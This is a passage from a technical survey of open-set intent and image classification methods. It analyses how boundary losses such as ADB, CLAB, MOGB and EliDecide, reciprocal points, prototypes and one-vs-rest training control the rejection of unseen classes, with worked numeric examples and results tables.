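All nine of the ADB paper's known-class F1 scores are higher. Reversing the formula shows that a score of $F$ requires a recall of at least $F/(2 - F)$. The third dataset, StackOverflow, contains titles of technical questions in 20 classes.

| Dataset | Known-class ratio | Known-class F1 | Lowest possible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 25% | 70.94 | 55% |
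| BANKING77 | 50% | 80.96 | 68% |
| BANKING77 | 75% | 86.29 | 76% |
| OOS | 25% | 76.80 | 62% |
| OOS | 50% | 85.00 | 74% |
| OOS | 75% | 88.58 | 80% |
| StackOverflow | 25% | 78.82 | 65% |
| StackOverflow | 50% | 85.68 | 75% |
| StackOverflow | 75% | 86.80 | 77% |

The true recall must be even higher, because precision is never perfect when some unseen messages get through. These scores are also for test messages, whereas the median divides the training messages. A network usually places new messages somewhat farther from the centroid than the ones it was trained on, so a boundary at the median should cover less than half of the test messages.

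A comparison in *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* supports the same conclusion. With 75% of the OOS classes known, balls set to contain 80% of each class's training messages reached an F1 of 72.70 over all classes, while ordinary ADB reached 88.83. The comparison is rough because the two systems used differently trained features. Still, a 16-point gap would be very surprising if ADB's balls contained only half of each class's training messages.

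Overlapping balls may be part of the explanation but cannot be all of it. Under ADB's decision rule, a lost-card message outside its own ball can still get the right label if it falls inside a large neighbouring one. DA-ADB uses the same loss but checks only the ball of the nearest centroid. On BANKING77 with 75% of the classes known, Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of 85.65 for DA-ADB over all classes, including the unseen one. That score requires at least 74% of the known messages, averaged over classes, to lie inside their own balls.

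Stopping training early would not explain the gap either, because the radii grow from small initial values and an early stop would leave coverage below one half.

Dropout could enlarge the radii. This common training technique sets a random part of a network's internal values to zero at each step, and engineers switch it off when the network is in use. If it were on while ADB fitted the radii, the random changes would scatter the feature vectors and lengthen their distances to the centroids. A boundary with the median of these longer distances as its radius would enclose more than half of the messages once dropout was off. The ADB paper does not mention whether dropout is active at this stage.

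Even a modest distortion of the distances could turn a median into a boundary around most of the class. If a class followed a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all 768 directions, nearly all its messages would lie at almost the same distance from the centroid. A radius only 5% above the median would then raise coverage from 50% to about 97%. Real features vary much more in some directions than in others, which would weaken the effect but not necessarily remove it. Whether such a distortion occurred is unknown, and the difference between the loss and the reported scores remains unexplained.

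### Tests with larger and smaller radii

Zhang and colleagues also tested the learned radii by multiplying them by different factors at test time. The unchanged radii performed best of those they tried, and the results were sensitive to the size of the balls. They interpret this as evidence that the boundaries are suitably tight.

The test suggests that the radii suited these benchmarks. It cannot show that the loss finds the best radius in general, because the comparison depends on the unseen messages in the test set, and the loss is calculated without them. If the classifier received far fewer unseen messages, a larger radius might do better, but training would still produce the original radius.

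The same factor can also change coverage by very different amounts. In the example with nine messages, multiplying the radius of 1.6 by 1.25 adds the messages at 1.8 and 2.0, which raises coverage from five messages to seven. In the Gaussian class with 768 dimensions, it would include nearly every message. Reporting coverage at each factor would be more informative, since it would also show how far the learned radii are from the median.

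### The same loss with a more flexible boundary

A stricter test of the loss is to use it where the shape of the boundary is not fixed. *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* includes such an experiment. Its method, EliDecide, gives each class an ellipsoid, which can be long in some directions and short in others. It learns a matrix $A_k$ for the class and accepts a message if

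$$\lVert A_k(\varphi - c_k)\rVert \le \Delta_k$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is fixed, not learned, and equals the mean distance of the class's training messages from the centroid. Training changes the matrix, which changes the ellipsoid's size and shape.

EliDecide's loss pushes the boundary outward when a known message lies outside it. Pseudo-open samples, mixed here from three known classes, push it inward. Samples inside the boundary push at full strength, and those outside push less the farther away they are. Zou, Zhang and colleagues kept the outward part and tested three replacements for the inward part. The first is ADB's inward pull. The second is the loss of Liu and colleagues, which adds messages from other known classes. The third uses pseudo-open samples, but only those inside the boundary. The table gives F1 over all classes on OOS, with ordinary ADB from the same study for comparison.

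| Boundary and source of the inward push | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid, ADB loss | 37.42 | 59.21 | 74.19 |
| Ellipsoid, Liu and colleagues' loss | 42.49 | 60.67 | 74.53 |
| Ellipsoid, pseudo-open samples inside only | 54.15 | 83.71 | 86.52 |
| Ellipsoid, full EliDecide loss | 84.48 | 88.57 | 90.21 |
| Ball, ordinary ADB | 79.18 | 85.77 | 88.83 |

The ellipsoids scored 47 points lower with the ADB loss than with EliDecide's own loss when a quarter of the classes were known, and 16 points lower when three quarters were. They even did worse than a softmax threshold of 0.5, which scored 51.36, 77.99 and 84.29 in the same study. The ellipsoid paper attributes the drop to the ADB loss, which uses information from only a single class and none about how the classes relate to each other.

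The last row shows that the same loss works well with balls, so this result does not count against ADB's radii. The difference is that a ball has one radius to learn, while an ellipsoid has a matrix of 768 × 768, or about 590,000, numbers, and each OOS intent has only 100 training messages. With so many numbers to adjust, training can usually find a matrix that puts every training message exactly on the boundary. The ADB loss is then zero, and minimizing it does not shrink the ellipsoid any further.

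The feature vectors of a hundred training messages also vary in at most 99 directions around their mean, the class centroid. In the other 669 or more directions, no training message differs from the centroid, so plain gradient descent on the ADB loss would leave the ellipsoid's extent at its starting value. An unseen message that differs from the class mainly in those directions could easily fall inside the ellipsoid.

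The scores fit this account because they fall steeply as the share of unseen messages in the test set rises, as false acceptances would cause. The score of 74.19 is also above the maximum of about 67 possible with half coverage, so rejecting too many known messages cannot be the main problem in that case. Pseudo-open samples address the weakness because they lie between classes, where no message of the class pushes the boundary inward. Using only the samples inside the boundary raised F1 by 12 to 25 points over the ADB loss.

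A ball does not have this weakness, because its single radius limits every direction. Known messages that vary in only 99 directions still determine how far the boundary extends in all 768. Much of ADB's protection against unseen messages therefore comes from the choice of a ball, which Zhang and colleagues made before they defined the loss.

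## How do later boundary losses change the shape and the balance?

Later methods keep a closed boundary around each known class but fit it differently. In DA-ADB, Zhang and colleagues changed only the features, so the loss is still lowest when the boundary contains half of the class's training examples. Other successors change the balance between growing and shrinking the boundary, use several balls per class, or replace the ball with an ellipsoid. Most of these also train with stand-ins for unseen classes.

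### Other known classes as negative examples

The ADB loss looks only at a class's own messages. CLAB, the method of Liu and colleagues, also looks at messages from other known classes. For each training message $i$ it draws one random message with a different label and measures that message's distance $d_i^-$ to the centroid of class $y_i$. It then adds two terms to the ADB loss $\mathcal{L}_b$:

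$$\mathcal{L}_b + \frac{\omega}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\max\big(0,\; d_i^- - (\Delta_{y_i} + e)\big) + \max\big(0,\; (\Delta_{y_i} + s) - d_i^-\big)\Big]$$

If the other message lies more than $e$ beyond the boundary, the first term enlarges the ball. If it lies inside the ball or less than $s$ outside it, the second term shrinks the ball. A message between the two margins has no effect. Liu and colleagues choose $e$ between 0.5 and 1.2, $s$ between 0 and 0.5, and the weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1. They scale all feature vectors to length 1, so no distance can exceed 2.

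The slope of this loss shows what the new terms do to coverage. If $F_{\text{far}}$ is the fraction of the other messages beyond the outer margin and $F_{\text{near}}$ the fraction within the inner one, the slope is zero when coverage is

$$C = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\omega}{2}\,(F_{\text{far}} - F_{\text{near}})$$

Take the nine lost-card messages from before, whose median distance is 1.6, and set $\omega = 0.5$.

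| Messages from other classes | Target coverage | Best radius | Lost-card messages inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| All far | 75% | 2.0 | 7 of 9 |
| Half far, half near | 50% | 1.6 | 5 of 9 |
| All near | 25% | 1.3 | 3 of 9 |

The range is much narrower for small weights. *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* lists a weight of 0.1 for its rerun of CLAB's released code, which keeps the target coverage between 45% and 55%. A coverage of 55% would limit F1 on the known classes to about 71, yet the rerun reached an F1 of 89.42 over all classes on OOS with 75% of the classes known. CLAB therefore has the same unexplained gap between its loss and its scores as ADB.

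Like ADB, CLAB can't detect messages from unseen classes that fall inside a ball. It adjusts the ball based only on other known classes, so it sets the boundary poorly when those classes are far away and an unseen class is close. If the bank's other intents are all far from "lost card", the "lost card" ball expands, even if mortgage questions lie just outside it.

A second problem with random sampling is that it can draw a close neighbour too rarely to affect the radius. Suppose "lost card" is one of 19 known intents, and one of the other 18 lies right beside it while the remaining 17 are far away. Only one draw in 18 comes from the close neighbour, so the target coverage at $\omega = 0.5$ is 72%. The best radius is 2.0, the same as if the neighbour did not exist.

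CLAB also changes the features through contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of messages with the same intent together and pushes those with different intents apart. Liu and colleagues tested both changes with 25% of the classes known. The table shows F1 over all classes.

| Features | Boundary loss | BANKING77 | OOS | StackOverflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | ADB | 71.62 | 77.19 | 80.83 |
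| Softmax | CLAB | 73.10 | 78.86 | 83.35 |
| Contrastive | ADB | 74.11 | 79.25 | 84.41 |
| Contrastive | CLAB | 75.87 | 81.26 | 86.03 |

The new boundary loss adds 1.6 to 2.0 points on contrastive features, and contrastive features add 2.4 to 2.8 points when used with the new loss. The first row is harder to compare with the others because it repeats results from the original ADB paper, which did not scale its vectors to length 1. On BANKING77 with softmax features, the new loss's advantage over that row shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.4 when 75% of the classes are known.

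Liu and colleagues also varied the learned radii at test time, as Zhang and colleagues had done. On contrastive features, CLAB's radii worked best unchanged, while ADB's worked best at 95% of their learned size, so Liu and colleagues conclude that ADB's boundaries are too loose. This is odd, because ADB's loss is lowest when half of the training messages fall outside the boundary. It again suggests that the trained radii are larger than the median distance.

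### Balls for images, with a price on volume

A similar loss appeared for images in 2026. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection*, learn one ball per known class and train the centres, the radii and the network together. Write $s_{ik} = \lVert \varphi_i - c_k \rVert^2 - R_k^2$, which is negative inside ball $k$ and positive outside it. Apart from a term that keeps the network's weights small, the loss for class $k$ is

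$$R_k^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n_k^+}\sum_{y_i = k}\max(0,\, s_{ik}) + \frac{1}{\mu n_k^-}\sum_{y_i \ne k}\max(0,\, -s_{ik})$$

where $n_k^+$ and $n_k^-$ count the training examples of class $k$ and of the other known classes. The first two terms are those of Ruff and colleagues' one-class method. The third penalises examples of other known classes that lie inside the ball.

This loss has the adjustable balance that ADB lacks. If the features and centres are fixed and a fraction $q$ of the other classes' examples lies inside the ball, the best radius leaves about

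$$\nu\left(1 + \frac{q}{\mu}\right)$$

of the class's own examples outside. With $\nu = \mu = 0.1$ and no intruders, that is 10%. If 5% of the other classes' examples are inside, it rises to 15%. Intruders therefore shrink the ball, but distant classes do not enlarge it, as they do in CLAB.

Training the network at the same time creates a new risk, because it can shrink the balls by moving the known examples instead of excluding anything. Yang and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial two-dimensional data, training on four known classes and testing with an additional arc-shaped class close to one of them. Replacing a linear network with a deep one reduced the average radius from 0.64 to 0.29. The deep network classified 97% of the known examples correctly, but its AUROC for detecting the unseen class was only 0.58, hardly better than chance, because it had mapped the unseen examples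 towards the balls. This is one small experiment with a single random seed, but it shows that boundaries can look tight in feature space and still accept unseen inputs.

On three standard image datasets with two or three known classes, the method had the highest AUROC in 28 of 30 comparisons with other ball-based methods. Yang and colleagues compute AUROC by comparing each known class with all the rest, so a method can also score higher by separating the known classes from one another.

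*Improving Open-world Continual Learning under the Constraints of Scarce Labeled Data* (2025) applies related boundaries to systems that gain new classes over time. Its method also learns a centroid and a radius for each class, and it enforces a margin between classes.

### Several balls for one class

More negative examples don't help if a ball is the wrong shape. Suppose customers report lost cards in two different ways, and the messages form two clusters of radius 1, centered at (1, 4) and (7, 4). The centroid of the class is at (4, 4), where there are no lost-card messages. A single ball needs a radius of 4 to hold both clusters and covers an area of $16\pi$, while two balls of radius 1 cover only $2\pi$. An unseen message at (4, 4) lies exactly on the centroid, so the single ball accepts it at any radius.

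Li, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) make this argument for their method, MOGB, in *Multi-Granularity Open Intent Classification via Adaptive Granular-Ball Decision Boundary*. As evidence, they cite an earlier test in which only 57% of the known intents in a version of Larson and colleagues' dataset followed a Gaussian distribution. This figure only partly supports their argument, because a class spread evenly through a ball fits it perfectly without being Gaussian, and a Gaussian class may be far too elongated to fit a ball.

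MOGB finds its balls by repeated splitting, starting with one ball that contains the training messages of all known classes. The label of a ball is its most common class, and its purity is the share of messages with that label. MOGB splits any ball that has a purity below a limit (0.9 in the experiments) and holds more than a set number of messages, until no such ball remains. To split a ball, it picks one random message from each class in the ball and assigns every other message to the nearest of these.

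Suppose a ball holds 6 lost-card messages, 4 about top-ups and 2 about exchange rates, and the limit is 5 messages. Its purity is 0.5, so it splits into three. The first new ball might hold 5 lost-card messages, the second the 4 top-up messages and the remaining lost-card message, and the third the 2 exchange-rate messages. None of them splits again, because the first and third are pure and the second, with a purity of 0.8, has only 5 messages.

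A final filter removes balls that are too mixed or too small. If it requires a purity of 0.9 and more than 2 messages, only the first ball remains. Messages that the other two would have accepted are rejected unless another ball contains them. On BANKING77 with 39 known classes, keeping all balls with more than one message gave 314 boundaries. The best results came with a limit of 5, which left 104. A limit of 19 left 43, about one per class, and performance fell.

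MOGB sets the radius of each ball without a boundary loss, using the mean distance of the ball's messages from their centroid. For the nine lost-card messages, the radius would be 1.87 and the ball would contain six of them. The settings that the ellipsoid paper lists for its rerun use the largest distance instead, so the ball would contain all nine. This choice of radius affects the balance of the two risks more than many changes to a loss do.

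At test time, MOGB considers only the balls that contain a message and chooses the one with the nearest centre. This avoids a flaw in ADB's rule, which can assign a message to a class whose ball does not contain it. The published distance formula actually computes cosine similarity, which is highest for the closest centre, so implementations must replace it with a true distance.

The splitting rule does not fully solve the problem that motivates it. A ball splits only if it contains a mixture of known classes. An unseen class has no training examples and cannot cause a split, so the rule again uses other known classes as proxies for unseen ones. If no other known class lies between or around the two lost-card clusters, they can stay together in one pure ball.

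Xu and colleagues avoid this by using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to split every intent into two clusters regardless of what lies nearby. They also divide each coordinate by its spread within the cluster, so their boundaries are ellipsoids with axes parallel to the coordinate axes. The radius is the mean distance plus $\lambda$ standard deviations. For the nine lost-card messages, it would be 2.3 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 2.7 at $\lambda = 1$, which would put seven or eight of them inside the boundary. Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ using some out-of-scope examples, so whether the radius is right depends on how closely these examples resemble later requests.

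MOGB also trains its features to suit several balls per class, by alternating between splitting the classes and moving each message closer to the nearest centre of its own class. Li and colleagues removed each part in turn, with 25% of the classes known. SNIPS is a set of 14,484 voice commands covering seven intents.

| Features | Boundaries | StackOverflow | SNIPS | BANKING77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
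| MOGB | Several balls | 84.43 | 72.20 | 75.19 |
| MOGB | One ball | 75.82 | 68.88 | 74.25 |
| Softmax | Several balls | 79.72 | 68.94 | 71.55 |
| Softmax | One ball | 80.06 | 67.54 | 72.20 |

On ordinary softmax features, using several balls raised F1 by 1.4 points on SNIPS and slightly lowered it on the other two datasets. Most of the benefit appeared only when several balls were combined with MOGB's own features. On StackOverflow, using only several balls or only MOGB's features did worse than using neither. It makes sense that the features did worse alone, because training that gathers a class around several centres makes a single ball fit badly. These results give little support to the claim that known classes need several balls when a standard network represents them.

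### From a ball to an ellipsoid

Zou, Zhang and colleagues keep one region per class but let it stretch into an ellipsoid. In EliDecide's rule, $\lVert A_k(\varphi - c_k)\rVert \le \Delta_k$, training changes only the matrix $A_k$, while $\Delta_k$ stays at the class's mean distance. The axes of the ellipsoid are the eigenvectors of $A_k^\top A_k$, the directions in which that matrix only stretches or shrinks. If the eigenvalue for an axis is $\lambda$, the ellipsoid extends $\Delta_k/\sqrt{\lambda}$ from $c_k$ along it. Learning the matrix is easier than learning the axes directly, which would require gradient descent to keep them perpendicular at every step.

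Consider four lost-card messages at (−1, 4), (5, 4), (2, 3) and (2, 5). Their centroid is (2, 4), and they lie 3, 3, 1 and 1 from it, so $\Delta = 2$. A circle around all four has a radius of 3 and an area of $9\pi$, or 28.3. The matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

gives an ellipse that extends 3 horizontally and 1 vertically. It passes through all four messages and has an area of $3\pi$, or 9.4. Even a circle of radius 2, which leaves out two of the messages, is larger than this ellipse.

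A mortgage question at (2, 6) is 2 units from the centroid, so the larger circle accepts it. The ellipse rejects it because $A$ maps its difference from the centroid, (0, 2), to (0, 4), whose length of 4 is greater than $\Delta$.

Two losses fit the matrix. Write $r$ for $\lVert A_k(\varphi - c_k)\rVert$. For a known message of class $k$, the expansion loss is

$$\max(0,\; r - \Delta_k)$$

which is positive only if the message lies outside the ellipsoid. For a pseudo-open sample, the contraction loss is

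$$\begin{cases} \Delta_k - r + \beta & \text{if } r < \Delta_k \\ \beta\, e^{\Delta_k - r} & \text{if } r \ge \Delta_k \end{cases}$$

with $\beta = 0.5$.

If the mortgage question were a pseudo-open sample, the circle of radius 3 would give $r = 1.33$ and a contraction loss of 1.17, while the ellipse would give $r = 4$ and a loss of 0.07. The expansion loss is zero in both cases, so training would favour the ellipse.

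This also changes the balance, because known messages inside the boundary no longer pull it inward and coverage is no longer tied to one half. If few pseudo-open samples come near a class, its ellipsoid can grow until it holds nearly all the training messages. The constant $\beta$ then controls the balance between the two risks. In tests, the boundaries were too wide when $\beta$ was small and rejected too many known messages when it was large.

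As in CLAB, the features come from contrastive learning and have length 1. The ablations on OOS show how much these choices contribute to F1 over all classes.

| Version | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EliDecide | 84.48 | 88.57 | 90.21 |
| Softmax instead of contrastive features | 83.78 | 87.25 | 89.67 |
| No scaling to length 1 | 81.46 | 87.02 | 90.80 |

Contrastive learning adds between 0.5 and 1.3 points. Scaling adds 3.0 points when a quarter of the classes are known but subtracts 0.6 when three quarters are. Zou and colleagues suggest that compact classes matter most when there are few known classes to learn from and many unseen ones to reject. These effects are all much smaller than the 47 points lost when the ADB loss replaced EliDecide's own, so the method depends most on its pseudo-open samples.

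### Where mixed samples fall

EliDecide makes each pseudo-open sample from three known messages with different labels:

$$\varphi' = \lambda_1\varphi_1 + \lambda_2\varphi_2 + \lambda_3\varphi_3$$

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are positive and sum to 1. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how equal they are. At the chosen value of 0.6, one weight is usually much larger than the others, so the sample lies close to one class but is shifted towards two others.

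Suppose messages about lost cards, top-ups and exchange rates lie at (2, 4), (6, 4) and (4, 0). Mixing them with weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 puts the sample at (2.7, 3.8), 0.7 from the lost-card message, where it can push that class's boundary inward. Equal weights put it at (4, 2.7), in the gap between the classes. When $\alpha$ is large, the weights are usually nearly equal. Varying $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 10 made little difference in the experiments, but performance on StackOverflow fell sharply somewhere between 10 and 50, because samples in the gaps barely contract the boundaries.

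The method assumes that unseen inputs also lie between known classes. *OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2023) states this assumption for images, and mixes each feature vector with the closest vector from another class so that the result is not too easy to reject. In the bank example, the assumption is plausible for a question about an exchange fee, which shares features with several known intents, but less plausible for a request unrelated to banking.

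Mixing can only produce samples within the convex hull of the known features, which is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) points this out for a similar method on images. In the example, the hull is the triangle with the three messages at its corners. An unseen message at (0, 4) lies outside it, so no choice of weights can produce a sample there.

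An ellipse still gives some protection because it is symmetric about its centre. A sample at (4, 4), halfway between the lost-card and top-up messages, pushes the lost-card boundary inward on the right and, by the same amount, on the left, which faces the unseen message at (0, 4). But this works only along directions in which the mixtures vary. If training has drawn each class close to its centroid, mixtures of 38 known classes vary mainly in 37 of the 768 directions. The boundary does little to exclude an unseen class that differs from a known one in any other direction.

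Scaling the features to length 1 creates a further mismatch between pseudo-open samples and real messages. Every real message then lies on the surface of a sphere, whether its class is known or unseen, but a mixture of different points on that surface lies inside the sphere. For example, mixing three perpendicular unit vectors equally gives a vector of length 0.58, and mixing them with weights 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 gives one of length 0.82. EliDecide's formula doesn't rescale the mixture to length 1, so its pseudo-open samples lie where no real message can. They can still show in which direction a class should contract, but not reliably how far.

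One remedy is to add samples from outside the known data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) argues that mixtures alone do not cover enough of the space, so it combines equal mixtures of two images with the same number of artificial feature vectors. It draws these vectors from the low-density part of a Gaussian fitted to all the training data. They can fall outside the convex hull, but their positions depend on the spread of the known classes, so they may still miss where a particular unseen class appears.

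## How do training losses make room for unseen classes?

A boundary fitted to fixed features cannot reject a mortgage question if the network maps it among the lost-card messages. Another family of losses trains the network itself, so that the known classes take up only part of the feature space and unseen inputs tend to fall elsewhere. Most of these losses add a classification term, which measures the empirical risk, to a term that serves as a proxy for the risk from unseen classes. Some use only examples of the known classes, while others also train on known unknowns.

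### Reciprocal points and ARPL

Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points*, represent each class by a point that stands for everything the class is not. The network assigns an input to the class whose reciprocal point is farthest away. With one reciprocal point $p_k$ per class, the probabilities are

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{\tau d_k}}{\sum_j e^{\tau d_j}}, \qquad d_k = \lVert \varphi - p_k \rVert^2$$

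where $\tau$ controls how sharply they respond to distance. The loss for a training example of class $y$ is

$$-\ln P(y) + \lambda\,(d_y - R_y)^2$$

The logarithmic term represents the empirical risk. The other term keeps examples of a class at roughly the same distance from the class's reciprocal point, using a learned margin $R_y$. Chen and colleagues equate this second term with open-space risk.

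Suppose the model uses a single feature, with the reciprocal points of "lost card" at −0.5 and "failed top-up" at 0.5. A lost-card message at 1 has squared distances of 2.25 and 0.25 from these points, so with $\tau = 1$ its classification loss is 0.13. If the margin is 2 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the margin term adds only 0.006. A mortgage question is not in the training data, so it contributes nothing to the loss.

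At test time, the system accepts an input if its largest distance to any reciprocal point exceeds a cut-off. A mortgage question at 0 has a squared distance of 0.25 to both points, so a cut-off of 1 rejects it. But it accepts everything above 0.5 or below −0.5, including an input at one million. The rule rejects a bounded region and accepts everything outside it, which is the reverse of a closed ball. Its open-space risk is close to 1 by the original definition.

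Chen and colleagues argue that the margin term confines all other inputs to within $R_y$ of the reciprocal point. However, the term contains only examples of class $y$, so the loss does not enforce this. The claim roughly held in one of their tests, which used handwritten digits as known classes and pictures of clothing as unseen ones. The clothing mostly lay inside the ring formed by the digits, with some overlap. The method seems to depend on the fact that many networks tend to give unfamiliar inputs short feature vectors.

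The classification term does little for rejection on its own. Each squared distance expands to $\lVert\varphi\rVert^2 - 2\varphi\cdot p_k + \lVert p_k\rVert^2$, and $\lVert\varphi\rVert^2$ is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it. What remains is an ordinary linear classifier. On a dataset of aircraft photographs with 180 known and 120 unseen types, Chen and colleagues varied the weight on the margin term:

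| Weight $\lambda$ | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6% | 0.646 |
| 0.01 | 87.9% | 0.825 |
| 0.1 | 88.8% | 0.831 |
| 1 | 86.7% | 0.817 |

Reciprocal points without the margin term did worse than an ordinary softmax network, which had an AUROC of 0.771. A larger weight $\lambda$ on the open-space term reduces the learned margin and with it the size of the whole feature space, which eventually crowds the known classes. On a version of ImageNet with few images in most classes, the weight hardly mattered, and AUROC stayed between 0.544 and 0.551. Scheirer and colleagues' $\lambda_r$ multiplies the empirical risk instead, so raising it has the opposite effect to raising $\lambda$.

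Adversarial reciprocal point learning (ARPL) changes both terms. As van den Bergh and colleagues write it, the logits for $D$ features are

$$z_k = \frac{1}{D}\lVert\varphi - p_k\rVert^2 - \varphi\cdot p_k$$

and the loss adds a one-sided margin to the softmax loss on these logits:

$$-\ln\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} + \lambda\,\max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{D}\lVert\varphi-p_y\rVert^2 - \rho\Big)$$

The margin term now penalises an example only if it lies too far from its reciprocal point. With $\rho = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the lost-card message at 1 has a total loss of 0.07, of which the margin term contributes 0.025. The term keeps the training examples of a class in or near a ball, but ARPL has no rule that rejects inputs outside the ball. Its largest logit can grow with the square of the feature vector's length, so a cut-off on that logit leaves the accepted region unbounded. A fuller version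 also trains a generator to produce artificial images that are hard to classify, but van den Bergh and colleagues left the generator out because it requires too much computation on large datasets.

### Prototypes and anchors

The more common approach pulls each class together around a point of its own, called a prototype. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, use a loss that, for one example, is

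$$-\ln\frac{e^{-\tau\lVert\varphi-m_y\rVert^2}}{\sum_k e^{-\tau\lVert\varphi-m_k\rVert^2}} + \lambda\,\lVert\varphi-m_y\rVert^2$$

where $m_k$ is the prototype of class $k$. The logarithm again carries the empirical risk, and the centre term makes the classes compact in the hope that this leaves room for unseen inputs.

Suppose the prototypes of lost card, failed top-up and exchange rate lie at (2, 4), (6, 4) and (4, 0), with $\tau = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. A lost-card message at (3, 4) has a classification loss of 0.02 and a centre loss of 0.10, so the centre loss keeps pulling it towards its prototype even when its label is almost certain. Raising $\lambda$ strengthens this pull. Without the classification loss, the network could reduce the total loss to zero by putting all messages and prototypes at the same point.

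If all the points have the same length, a prototype at $m$ and a reciprocal point at $-m$ give identical class probabilities for the same $\tau$. In that case, the two methods differ only in the term they add to the loss and in their rule for rejection.

A cut-off on the distance to the nearest prototype would accept only inputs inside a finite set of balls around the prototypes. Genç and colleagues instead score inputs by their class probabilities, which softmax can push close to 1 even far from every prototype. Making the known classes compact also doesn't control where unseen inputs land. In Chen and colleagues' test with digits and clothing, a prototype loss left the unseen clothing spread across the whole feature space, and much of it overlapped with the digits.

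*Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (Brignac and Mahalanobis, 2024) describes class anchor clustering, in which the loss draws each class towards a fixed anchor. The anchors are standard basis vectors, such as (1, 0, 0) for the first of three classes, and the system rejects any input whose output is too far from the nearest one. A message with the output (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) lies 0.24 from its anchor, while one at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) lies 0.73 from the nearest. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system accepts only the first. The accepted region in this output space consists of three balls, so it is bounded however well training works.

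### A pull that depends on the example

Compactness is hardest to achieve when the classes are nearly alike, as with species of birds. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by adjusting the pull on each training example. It starts from label smoothing, which subtracts a smoothing coefficient $\varepsilon$ from the correct class's usual target of 1 and divides it equally among all $C$ known classes. The target $S_k$ is then $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/C$ for the correct class and $\varepsilon/C$ for each of the others.

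They apply it to four losses that scale feature vectors to length 1. The simplest is a prototype loss with these soft targets:

$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\sum_k S_k\lVert\varphi-\mu_k\rVert^2 + \ln\sum_k e^{-\lVert\varphi-\mu_k\rVert^2/2\tau}$$

The sum on the left, called alignment, pulls an example towards its class vector $\mu_k$. The logarithm, called uniformity, pushes it away from all class vectors. Smoothing changes only $S_k$, so it weakens the pull but not the push.

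SmoothOperator gives each example $i$ its own coefficient:

$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{2\varepsilon}{1+e^{|\alpha| u_i}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the highest probability that a small classifier, trained alongside the network, assigns to any wrong class, minus the probability it assigns to the correct one. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the coefficient depends on $u_i$. The effect with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, $|\alpha| = 3$ and 100 known bird species is as follows.

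| Photograph | Correct class | Strongest wrong class | $\varepsilon_i$ | Target for correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Ambiguous | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Confidently wrong | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Suppose the clear photograph lies exactly on its class vector, all class vectors are perpendicular, and $\tau = 0.1$. Its loss is about 5.5, compared with less than 0.01 without smoothing. Moving it slightly towards the other classes would lower the loss, so training no longer pulls it all the way onto the class vector. Training still pulls the confidently wrong photograph towards its correct class with almost full strength. DA-ADB also puts more pressure on hard examples, but does so by changing the lengths of feature vectors.

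Bahavan and colleagues tested the four losses on birds, cars and aircraft. Classes became more compact in 11 of the 12 combinations of loss and dataset and farther apart in all 12, but the effect on open-set performance was small and mixed. On the easier bird test, with maximum softmax probability as the score, the area under the OSCR curve rose from 64.0 to 65.2 for the loss above and fell from 65.6 to 65.2 for another. SmoothOperator has no term for unseen classes and doesn't bound the accepted region, which depends on the score used afterwards.

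### One-vs-rest outputs

A one-vs-rest network gives each class its own sigmoid output $s_k$ and treats examples of the other known classes as negatives. The usual loss for an example of class $y$ is

$$-\ln s_y - \sum_{k\neq y}\ln(1-s_k)$$

Suppose a question about exchange rates has logits of 0.1 for lost card, 1.0 for failed top-up and 2.0 for exchange rate. Its softmax loss is 0.42. Its one-vs-rest loss is 2.18, of which 0.13 comes from the correct class and the rest from the excessively high outputs for the other two classes.

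Jang and Kim argue that a network trained with softmax learns too little from such negatives. If training raises the exchange-rate logit to 6, the softmax probabilities of the other two classes fall below 0.01, and so do the gradients that would lower their logits. The sigmoid outputs for those classes remain at 0.52 and 0.73, so training with sigmoids continues to reduce them.

The loss summed over the other classes is part of the empirical risk and also has to serve as a proxy for the risk from unseen classes. The standard form gives this sum no separate weight. A weight above 1 would lower the outputs and lead to more rejections. Unseen inputs contribute nothing to the loss, so whether they are rejected depends on how much they resemble the negative examples. With a single output layer, each class still accepts a half-space of the features, so the region it accepts is unbounded.

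### Uniform outputs and short vectors for known unknowns

Known unknowns allow a loss to act directly on inputs that the system should reject. Suppose the bank's training set includes a question about the weather, and the network gives it the same logits as the exchange-rate question. The entropic open-set loss, from Dhamija and colleagues' *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, keeps the softmax loss for known examples and asks for equal probabilities on outliers:

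$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\ln p_y & \text{for a known example of class } y \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{K}\displaystyle\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k & \text{for a known unknown}\end{cases}$$

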